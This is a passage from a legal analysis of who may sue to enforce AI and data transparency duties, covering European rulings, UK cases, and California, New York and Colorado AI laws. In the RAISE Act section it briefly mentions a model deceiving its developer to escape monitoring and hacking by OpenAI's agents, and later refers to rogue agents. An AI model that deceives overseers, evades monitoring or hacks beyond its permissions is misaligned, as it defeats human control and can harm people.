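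The two systems are closer on risk. In a 2024 case, an electronics shop mistakenly gave a customer's paperwork, including his income and bank details, to another shopper and got it back within half an hour. The Court of Justice held that a purely hypothetical risk of misuse does not justify compensation if the other person never learned what the papers contained. This reasoning is similar to that of Judge Rushing of the Fourth Circuit.

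### A phone contract for ten euros a month

A mobile phone company in Austria refused a woman a contract worth €10 a month because an automated credit check had rated her a poor risk. She asked Dun & Bradstreet Austria, which ran the check, how it had reached that result, but the firm cited trade secrecy.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice held that the claimant had a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles the firm had actually applied to her data. Giving her a complex formula would not be enough, because she could not understand it. Telling her how much the outcome would have changed if her data had been different might be enough. If the firm believes that an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must show the material to a regulator or judge, who decides how much she may see.

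Unlike Thomas Merck in the Sixth Circuit, she did not have to show what she could gain from the answer.

The right applies to automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. Scoring firms used to argue that their customers made the decision, much as an American vendor might blame the employer. The Court of Justice largely ruled out that defence in 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, when it held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it.

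Enforcement is slower than these principles suggest. An Austrian court had already ruled for the woman in 2019, but the city of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, thought the firm had explained enough. More than five years later she was still trying to get her explanation.

### When secrecy counts against the operator

The Dutch government used a system called SyRI to look for benefit and tax fraud. It combined different agencies' records, such as those on work, housing, debts and benefits, and flagged people for investigation. Officials ran it in poorer neighbourhoods. They did not tell people it had flagged them, and they refused to publish the risk model in case fraudsters learned to avoid it.

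Several civil-society groups and a trade union sued. Dutch law lets an organisation sue to protect interests that its own statutes commit it to defend, without naming a victim. In February 2020 a court in The Hague held that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life under the European Convention on Human Rights. Neither the judges nor the people the model flagged could check how it worked or whether it discriminated. The court treated this as a reason to stop the system, and the government did not appeal.

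In *Clapper*, the American surveillance case, the plaintiffs lost because secrecy prevented them from proving that anyone was monitoring them. In the SyRI case, the state had to justify an interference with privacy, so its secrecy left it without a defence. The cases therefore differ largely in who has to prove what, as well as in who may sue.

An English case had a similar outcome. Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner in Cardiff, said that police cameras had scanned his face twice, once while shopping and once at a protest. The software deleted his data almost immediately, and nobody stopped him. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that the police had acted unlawfully, partly because they had never checked whether the software was biased by race or sex. The manufacturer had refused to disclose the software's training data. EPIC's members got no such ruling in their case against the Postal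 Service.

Neither judgment opened the software to inspection. The Dutch risk model stayed secret, and in 2024 parliament passed a broader data-sharing law that critics called "Super SyRI".

### The AI Act

The EU's AI Act allows a wider range of complainants than the GDPR. Since August 2, 2026, any person or organisation with grounds to think that someone has broken the Act has been able to complain to a national market surveillance authority, the kind of body that checks whether products are safe. Complainants need not have been harmed or have a link to the data but, unlike the GDPR, the Act does not guarantee them a decision.

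The EU's AI Act also gives people a right to an explanation when an organisation uses certain high-risk AI systems, such as those for hiring or credit, to make a decision that significantly affects them. The organisation must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies even when a person made the final decision, a case the GDPR's right to an explanation may not cover.

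The article on explanations took effect on August 2, 2026, but a 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the rules that define and govern these high-risk systems until December 2, 2027. The right to an explanation will probably have little effect before then. Until then, complaints can concern only the parts of the Act already in force, such as its bans on some manipulative systems and some kinds of social scoring.

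### Lloyd v Google

British courts have been less willing to allow mass claims for money. In 2011 and 2012 Google secretly tracked iPhone users by bypassing the privacy settings in Apple's Safari browser. Richard Lloyd, a consumer campaigner, sued on behalf of more than four million people in England and Wales. He proposed the same sum for each person, which at £750 would have totalled about £3 billion. To avoid millions of separate inquiries, he did not try to prove what had happened to any individual.

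In *Lloyd v Google* (2021), the UK Supreme Court held unanimously that a compensation claim could not succeed on proof of a data protection breach alone. The law then in force gave compensation only for financial loss or distress caused by the breach. Lord Leggatt added that even a claim based on loss of control over data would need evidence of what Google had done with each person's data.

The result looks like *TransUnion*, but the UK Supreme Court was interpreting a statute, not a constitution, so Parliament could change the law to let people claim a fixed sum for a breach. Congress did that in the FCRA, and the US Supreme Court held that it was not enough without concrete harm. Leggatt also accepted that a representative could seek a ruling that Google had broken the law and leave damages for later, but it is hard to find someone to pay for such a case.

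Individual claims have since become easier. In 2025 the Court of Appeal considered claims by police officers whose pension administrator had posted their benefit statements to old addresses. It held that the officers did not have to prove that anyone had opened the envelopes or that their claims met a minimum level of seriousness, though any fear of misuse had to be well founded.

The British regulator can also act without proof of damage. In 2017 it found that a London hospital trust had broken the law by giving 1.6 million patients' records to Google's AI company DeepMind for an app that detects kidney injuries. A patient later sued over the same records on behalf of everyone affected, but the Court of Appeal rejected his case in December 2024.

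### Whether anyone gets to look inside

Dropping the harm requirement has clearly led to rulings that a US federal court would not have reached, but it has much less often given people access to the systems used to assess them. The Austrian phone customer won a right to an explanation but not to the model, and the Dutch groups won because the state had kept its risk model secret.

Regulators see more, but they are slow and rarely punish. The privacy group noyb calculated from official figures that only about 1.3 percent of cases before European data protection authorities between 2018 and 2023 ended in a fine. That figure understates the authorities' effect, since a company may fix a problem after one letter, but it suggests that European officials ration their effort much as American officials do.

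A foreign company may also ignore regulators. Authorities in Italy, Greece, France and the Netherlands have fined Clearview AI a total of €90.5 million for collecting people's faces without permission. Clearview, which has no office in the EU, says the GDPR does not apply to it. In Illinois, where people could sue without showing further harm, it agreed to a settlement restricting its sales across the United States.

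One of the fullest public examinations of a government scoring system in Europe began with a freedom of information request from journalists at Lighthouse Reports. Rotterdam had used a model to decide which welfare recipients to investigate for fraud, and the city gave the journalists the code and the model. They ran the model and reported in 2023 that being a woman, having children or speaking poor Dutch could raise a person's risk score.

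## What this means for transparency duties on AI developers

The public learned how Rotterdam's model worked because journalists asked for it. Legislatures can instead require developers to disclose how they built, tested or used a system, and several American states have done so since 2024. Whether anyone can enforce such a requirement in court depends largely on who is supposed to receive the information.

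Some laws require notice to a named person, such as a letter telling a rejected job applicant that software scored her. She already has a decision to complain about, so she is more likely than most plaintiffs to show a concrete injury. Other laws require publication, usually on the developer's website, and one reader among millions has a weaker claim. In *Akins*, the Supreme Court let voters sue over donor lists that the law required to be made public, but several appeals courts now ask how the missing information would have helped the plaintiff.

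A law may also require developers to report to a government office, which often keeps the reports confidential. If a developer conceals an accident from that office, it has withheld information from officials, not from the public, so an ordinary citizen has practically no informational injury to claim.

### Frontier safety laws in California and New York

California's SB 53, which has applied since January 1, 2026, covers frontier models, defined as general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A developer of such models with annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a framework explaining how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks, and must publish a report on each new model. *California Tech Legislation Roundup* (Williams and Tobin-Miyaji, 2025) describes a further duty to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services.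 Developers have 15 days to do this, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, will impose similar duties from January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed a broader version in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amend it. The amendments brought it closer to California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The final text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one, while California's limit is $1 million per violation.

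A new office within New York's Department of Financial Services will write the detailed rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Large developers must register with the office every two years and share its running costs, so its budget should not depend on legislative funding.

New York's RAISE Act imposes a narrow duty to report incidents. Losing control of a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it kills or injures someone. A model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring also counts, but only if this materially increases the risk of a catastrophe and the developer was not testing for that behaviour. Nobody reported any physical injury from the hacking by OpenAI's agents in July 2026, so a developer might not have to tell New York about a similar incident.

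The public will see little of what developers report. New York exempts incident reports from its public-records law, and from 2028 the office will publish only anonymised totals. Anyone may send the office a report, but the office is only required to review those from developers.

### Training data and hidden labels

California's AB 2013 has also been in effect since January 2026. PYMNTS's *California Tops States for AI and Social Platforms Accountability Rules* explains that developers of generative AI must publish summaries of their training data, including whether the sources are public or proprietary and how the developers collected it. The law does not name an enforcer. Officials would probably rely on the Unfair Competition Law, which a private person could also use if she lost money or property because of the violation.

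SB 942, California's law on AI-generated content, took effect on August 2, 2026. Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026) warned that a pending bill could greatly widen its scope. That bill, described in CalMatters' *SB 1000* (2026), became law on September 30. It extended SB 942 from systems with more than a million monthly users to any generative system that Californians can use, apart from some assistive technology for disabled people, which has longer to comply.

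Providers must embed a hidden mark in the images, video and audio their systems make, and offer a free tool that reads it. They no longer have to offer users a visible label. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1000* (2026) reports that the bill's sponsor worried such labels would lead people to trust everything without one. That concern is reasonable, but a person who looks at a fake photograph must now check it with the tool to tell whether the provider has obeyed the law.

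The California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 1000* (2026) lists the attorney general, city attorneys and county counsel as the law's enforcers. They can seek $5,000 per violation per day.

### Colorado's replacement law

Under Colorado's law, specific people receive information. The state passed a broad AI act in 2024 but repealed it in May 2026, before it took effect. Skadden's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act* (2026) calls the replacement a narrower framework focused on transparency.

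The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) covers software that materially influences decisions about jobs, housing, loans, insurance, health care, education or public benefits. A business must announce that it uses such software, and a prominent public notice is enough. If a decision goes against someone, the business has 30 days to send her a plain explanation of the decision and the software's role in it. She can then ask for the names of the software and its developer, correct false data about herself, and request a human review.

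That would help applicants like those in the Eightfold case. But the law does not cover advertising, so it would not have helped Neuhtah Opiotennione, who never saw the apartment adverts. It also gives nobody a right to have a score corrected, and it requires businesses to offer human review only as far as is "commercially reasonable".

The law applies to decisions made from January 1, 2027, but Colorado may not be able to enforce it then. Elon Musk's company xAI sued over the old act in April 2026, and LawFuel reports that a court order suspending enforcement also covers the new one. Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, reported that the suspension was still in place. Once the state finishes its rules, xAI has 28 days to file a motion, and the suspension lasts until 14 days after the court rules on it. If the state finished its rules on December 31,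 xAI would have until January 28 to file.

| Law, and its position in early December 2026 | What the developer or user must disclose | To whom | Who may enforce it | May a private person sue? | Could she show a concrete injury in federal court? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, in force | Safety framework, model reports, serious incidents, risks from internal use | The public and the Office of Emergency Services | Attorney general | No, except an employee punished for raising safety concerns | A reader probably not; a dismissed employee yes |
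| AB 2013, in force | Summary of training data | The public | No named enforcer | Perhaps, under the Unfair Competition Law, if she lost money or property | Yes, if a false summary made her pay more |
| SB 942, in force and amended in September | Hidden marks in AI-made images, video and audio, with a tool to read them | Anyone who checks the content | Attorney general, city attorneys, county counsel | No express right | Yes, if an unmarked fake cost her money, though causation would be hard to show |
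| RAISE Act, from January 1, 2027 | Much the same as SB 53, plus registration | The public and the Department of Financial Services | Attorney general; the department for registration | No | A reader probably not |
| Colorado SB 26-189, from January 1, 2027, enforcement suspended | Use of the software, an explanation after a bad outcome, technical documents | The person affected; the documents go to the business using the software | Attorney general | No | Often yes, if the explanation could have helped her |

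### The missing right to sue

When only officials may enforce a duty, private suits fail because there is no private right of action, whether or not the plaintiff has standing. A Coloradan who lost a job and never got the explanation she was owed might persuade a federal judge that she had a concrete injury. She would still lose, in federal or state court, because the legislature gave her no claim.

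EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* criticises this choice. The act's budget is the strongest evidence for its view. Legislators gave the attorney general's department $46,190 to carry out the law in its first budget year, assuming it would need 0.4 of an extra employee. The law will apply for only half that year, but 0.4 of an employee is still very little to cover every landlord, lender and employer in the state that uses such software.

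The legislature's summary, *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), explains that until 2030 the attorney general must also give a company 60 days to fix a violation, if it can be fixed, before suing. The act makes an exception for knowing or repeated violations. A business that carelessly sends no explanations can therefore wait until someone notices before fixing the problem.

The Colorado act does not affect other claims. A person who thinks the software discriminated against her can still sue under the state's anti-discrimination law, and an explanation naming the developer would help her decide whom to sue.

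### Developers get into court more easily

Federal courts have been hearing arguments about these laws anyway, because developers have challenged them. Besides its Colorado case, xAI sued California in December 2025, arguing that AB 2013 takes its trade secrets and forces it to speak. Under *Lujan*, the target of a regulation, such as a company that must publish information or risk a penalty, ordinarily has little trouble showing standing.

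An AI developer may be able to challenge a transparency duty before the state acts. Schwartz contrasts *Clapper*, the surveillance case, with *303 Creative LLC v. Elenis* (2023), in which a designer feared that Colorado would make her create wedding websites for same-sex couples. She had not yet designed a wedding website for anyone, but the Supreme Court let her sue. Schwartz thinks the Court valued her speech more than the *Clapper* plaintiffs' privacy. A more charitable explanation is that Colorado's law openly applied to businesses like hers, while the *Clapper* plaintiffs could not show that anyone was listening to them.

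Such challenges can succeed. California's children's privacy law used to require online businesses to assess their products' risks in writing. The Ninth Circuit found that this duty probably violated the First Amendment, and Frankfurt Kurnit's *California Legislation* (2026) reports that the state has now passed a new version without it. Federal judges therefore consider whether disclosure duties go too far much more often than whether companies obey them.

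### When a bad disclosure costs someone money

A person who lost money because of a false statement about AI has a tangible injury and does not need a transparency statute to sue. Thomas LoSavio, a retired lawyer in California, paid $8,000 for Tesla's Full Self-Driving package in 2017. Tesla had said its cars already had all the hardware needed to drive themselves. In August 2025 a federal judge let him represent other California buyers, although Tesla's arbitration clause kept many of them out of the class.

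The injury in such cases is the extra price customers paid, so they do not have to show that the AI gave a harmful answer. Suppose a company charges $25 a month for a chatbot it falsely describes as independently tested, and customers would otherwise have paid $20. After a year, each customer has lost $60, and 100,000 customers have lost $6 million.

A competitor may find it harder to show a loss. MillerKing, a small law firm in Illinois, sued DoNotPay for falsely advertising its software as a "robot lawyer". In November 2023 a federal judge dismissed the case for lack of standing because the firm had not shown that it lost any clients.

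Shareholders can sue if a false statement inflated the price they paid and the share price later fell because the truth came out. Upstart uses AI to assess borrowers for banks, and its executives said the model could respond quickly to changes in the economy. In May 2022 the company cut its revenue forecast, and its shares fell from about $77 to $34 in a day. An investor who bought 100 shares at the higher price and sold at the lower one lost about $4,300. Shareholders sued, and in 2023 a federal judge in Ohio let part of their case go ahead.

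A single broken promise can lead both buyers and shareholders to sue. Apple advertised the iPhone 16 with a much improved version of its assistant, Siri, then postponed the new features in March 2025. Buyers sued within weeks, saying they had overpaid for the phone. Shareholders sued that June, saying Apple had misled them about how soon the features would be ready.

A developer that publishes no training-data summary faces less risk of a shareholder lawsuit than one that publishes a false summary. In *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court held that shareholders cannot use the main federal rule against securities fraud to sue over a pure omission. They can sue over an omission under that rule only if it makes something the company did say misleading.

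The RAISE Act provides that a fall in share value is not damage to property, so a $1 billion drop in a company's market value does not count as a catastrophe under the Act. The provision does not stop shareholders from suing under securities law.

These suits protect people who bought something, and a job applicant with a low score usually hasn't. A false claim that the software was tested may be why she didn't get the job, but she has to prove that link without the evidence a buyer could use, such as a receipt or a share price.

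### Duties owed to one person

If a legislature wants private people to be able to enforce a transparency duty in federal court, Hua advises drafting rights that belong to identified individuals, because judges can more easily compare violations of such rights with traditional injuries. A duty to tell each applicant how software affected the decision about her fits that advice better than a duty to publish a general report.

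This solves the problem of plaintiffs with no personal connection to the breach, but it does not help someone like Thomas Merck, who lost because no explanation could have saved his job offer. A legislature can help such applicants by also giving them a right to have a person reconsider the decision. Failing to give notice would then deprive the applicant of a real opportunity. Colorado imposes both duties, but an employer could argue that reconsidering thousands of applications is not commercially reasonable.

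A duty to keep records would also help plaintiffs like Merck, who lacked evidence of how his first rejection had harmed him. Colorado requires businesses to keep, for at least three years, the records needed to show that they complied.

Disclosure duties owed to individuals are of little use against catastrophic risks. Nobody can predict whom a dangerous model will injure, so the only natural recipients of a frontier safety framework are the public and the state.

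### Naming an old harm

Hua also suggests that legislators say which traditional harm a law is meant to prevent. In *Hernandez v. Noom, Inc.* (2023), the plaintiff sued under Maryland's wiretapping law, alleging that a website had recorded visitors' mouse movements and typing so that its operators could replay them. The judge found no concrete injury because he or she read the law as a way to detect crime and limit interception, not to protect a right to be let alone. A sentence in the statute about privacy might have changed the result.

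Under *TransUnion*, a legislature cannot create a harm just by declaring that one exists. If a law said that every untested hiring model damages applicants' reputations, a judge would still ask who had seen the scores. Schwartz warns that much of modern data privacy law has this weakness. Since the 1970s it has rested on rules about how organisations collect, use and store information, and the common law had few such rules. Duties to test software or describe its training data have even less historical precedent.

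### Waiting until the data gets out

A safer option is to let people sue only after their data has been stolen or disclosed without permission, as California's general privacy law does for data breaches. In *Wynne v. Audi of America* (2022), the defendant argued that the plaintiff was complaining about only a procedural lapse. The court disagreed, because the law allowed her to sue only if such a theft or disclosure had occurred. Almost anyone who meets that condition will also satisfy Article III.

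But such a law makes everyone else wait. It does nothing for the 6,332 people whose false terrorist alerts stayed inside TransUnion, or for an applicant whose employer runs its own software and never shares the score. It suits duties of accuracy and security, but not a duty to disclose, where the complaint is that the information stayed hidden.

### Writing for state courts

A state can avoid Article III's concrete-harm rule by creating a private right to sue in its own courts. Illinois courts, for example, require an injury unless the statute specifies who may sue. A careful drafter would therefore write that any applicant who does not receive a required notice may recover $500, whether or not she suffered further harm.

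Hua considers state courts a natural place for privacy disputes and notes that at least ten state constitutions expressly protect privacy. If a defendant removes such a case to federal court and the judge finds no concrete injury, the judge must send it back to state court rather than dismiss it.

Arbitration clauses would still keep many customers out of court, and Congress could override the state law. The state may also withdraw the right to sue. California has just done so for some kinds of website tracking, leaving enforcement to its attorney general, according to Frankfurt Kurnit, and the change applies to some claims that were already pending.

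### Suing on the government's behalf

A legislature can also let private people bring the government's own claim. Under the federal False Claims Act, someone who knows that a company has cheated the government can sue it and usually keep 15 to 30 percent of what the government recovers. Jonathan Stevens, a former Vermont employee, accused a state agency of overstating its staff's hours to get federal money. In *Vermont Agency* (2000), the Supreme Court held that he had standing even though he had lost nothing himself, because the Act assigned him part of the government's claim, much as a creditor can sell a debt. But he lost the case because the Act does not allow these suits against states.

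Whistleblower rewards suit opaque systems unusually well, since the people who know about a skipped test often work for the company. An engineer whose employer faked test results to get paid for a federal benefits system could sue under the False Claims Act today for a share of the money recovered. SB 53 could have offered a similar reward. With a 25 percent share, an employee who exposed a violation that drew the maximum $1 million penalty would receive $250,000.

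The federal version faces a constitutional challenge. In *United States ex rel. Zafirov v. Florida Medical Associates* (2024), a doctor accused a group of healthcare businesses of overcharging Medicare. Judge Kathryn Mizelle of the federal court in Tampa dismissed the case. She accepted that the doctor had standing, but held that anyone who sues for the United States exercises so much public power that the Constitution requires them to be properly appointed. The Eleventh Circuit heard the appeal in December 2025. If Mizelle's reasoning prevails, Congress could not use this device to enforce AI disclosure duties, even if it solves the standing problem.

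Her reasoning would not bind a state enforcing its own law in its own courts. California already lets workers sue employers for penalties on the state's behalf, and the state takes most of the money. That scheme works less well in federal court, where the Ninth Circuit held in *Magadia v. Wal-Mart Associates* (2021) that a worker could not pursue a violation that had not affected him, because California's version differs too much from traditional suits on a government's behalf.

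Either version works only if somebody knows about the breach. If nobody inside the company noticed that a test was missing, the reward will not lead anyone to sue.

### A claim for one dollar

Chike Uzuegbunam was a student at a public college in Georgia when campus police stopped him from talking about his Christian faith outdoors. He sued, and the college dropped the policy. He still asked for nominal damages, a token sum such as one dollar that recognises a violation. In *Uzuegbunam v. Preczewski* (2021), the Supreme Court held 8–1 that his claim for nominal damages was enough to let the case continue.

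The ruling would help if a developer ignored a duty to publish for two years, then posted the missing document a week after someone sued. An order to publish would then be pointless, but the court could still hear a claim for one dollar over the past breach and decide whether the developer had broken the law.

The ruling concerns only redressability, though. Justice Thomas wrote that a plaintiff must still establish the other elements of standing, which include a concrete injury. Being silenced by the police is plainly a concrete injury, but *TransUnion* confirmed three months later that a statutory violation alone is not. Adding nominal damages to AB 2013 would stop developers from ending lawsuits by complying late, but it would not help a reader whom the missing summary never harmed.

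### The case against private suits

Critics of private enforcement can point to California's Proposition 65, which since the 1980s has required businesses to warn people about chemicals that cause cancer or birth defects. Anyone may sue in the public interest over a missing warning, even if they were not harmed, and keep a quarter of the penalty. Because a warning costs less than a lawsuit, businesses post warnings widely, including in parking garages, and most people ignore them. Employers who feared similar suits might tell every applicant that they "may use automated tools", whether or not they do, and applicants would not learn which employers actually use them.

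Private suits could also make developers less candid. The state complaints against OpenAI already quote the company's own admissions about rogue agents. If every reader could sue as well, a company's lawyers would have a strong reason to classify fewer events as incidents and keep their descriptions vague. New York's confidentiality rule and its defence for reasonable statements made in good faith reduce that risk, but they also leave the public knowing less.

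Compliance costs money even when nobody sues. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) complains that Colorado has published no estimate of what its draft rules will cost businesses. The attorney general has promised to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations", but Crenshaw replies that the promise is not binding and asks that businesses get at least twelve months to comply. With private enforcement, businesses would not have even that promise, because no official can guarantee that private plaintiffs will show the same restraint.

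These are good reasons to limit private suits, but weaker reasons to ban them. A legislature can cap damages, as Illinois did after the White Castle case, or give companies time to correct an honest mistake. It can also choose who enforces each disclosure duty based on who the disclosure is for. The Proposition 65 problem arises because anyone can sue over a warning meant for everyone. An applicant who asks why software rejected her and gets no answer is a much better plaintiff, and there are too many like her for a state office to handle. Officials are better placed to enforce a duty to report incidents, because few people outside government could judge whether a developer should have filed a report, and the threat of mass litigation might well discourage reporting.

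### The White House accord

Some transparency commitments have no enforcer. On September 29, 2026, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later.

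The commitments are voluntary. If a company misses the deadline, no official can fine it for that, and no private person can get a court to make it hire an auditor. Most plaintiffs would have trouble showing standing, but even a plaintiff with standing would lose because the accord creates no legal duty.

The FTC or a state attorney general could treat a developer's false claim about an independent audit as deceptive, and shareholders could sue if the claim inflated the price of their shares. FTC enforcement looks doubtful, since the agency's chair also co-chairs the president's AI task force.

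State law can also make the promise binding. SB 53 and the RAISE Act require large developers to publish a framework describing how they use outsiders to assess catastrophic risks, and both laws penalise developers that do not follow their own frameworks. If OpenAI wrote an annual outside audit into its framework and then skipped it, California's attorney general could seek a penalty of up to $1 million. But each company writes its own framework, so it can leave the audit out.
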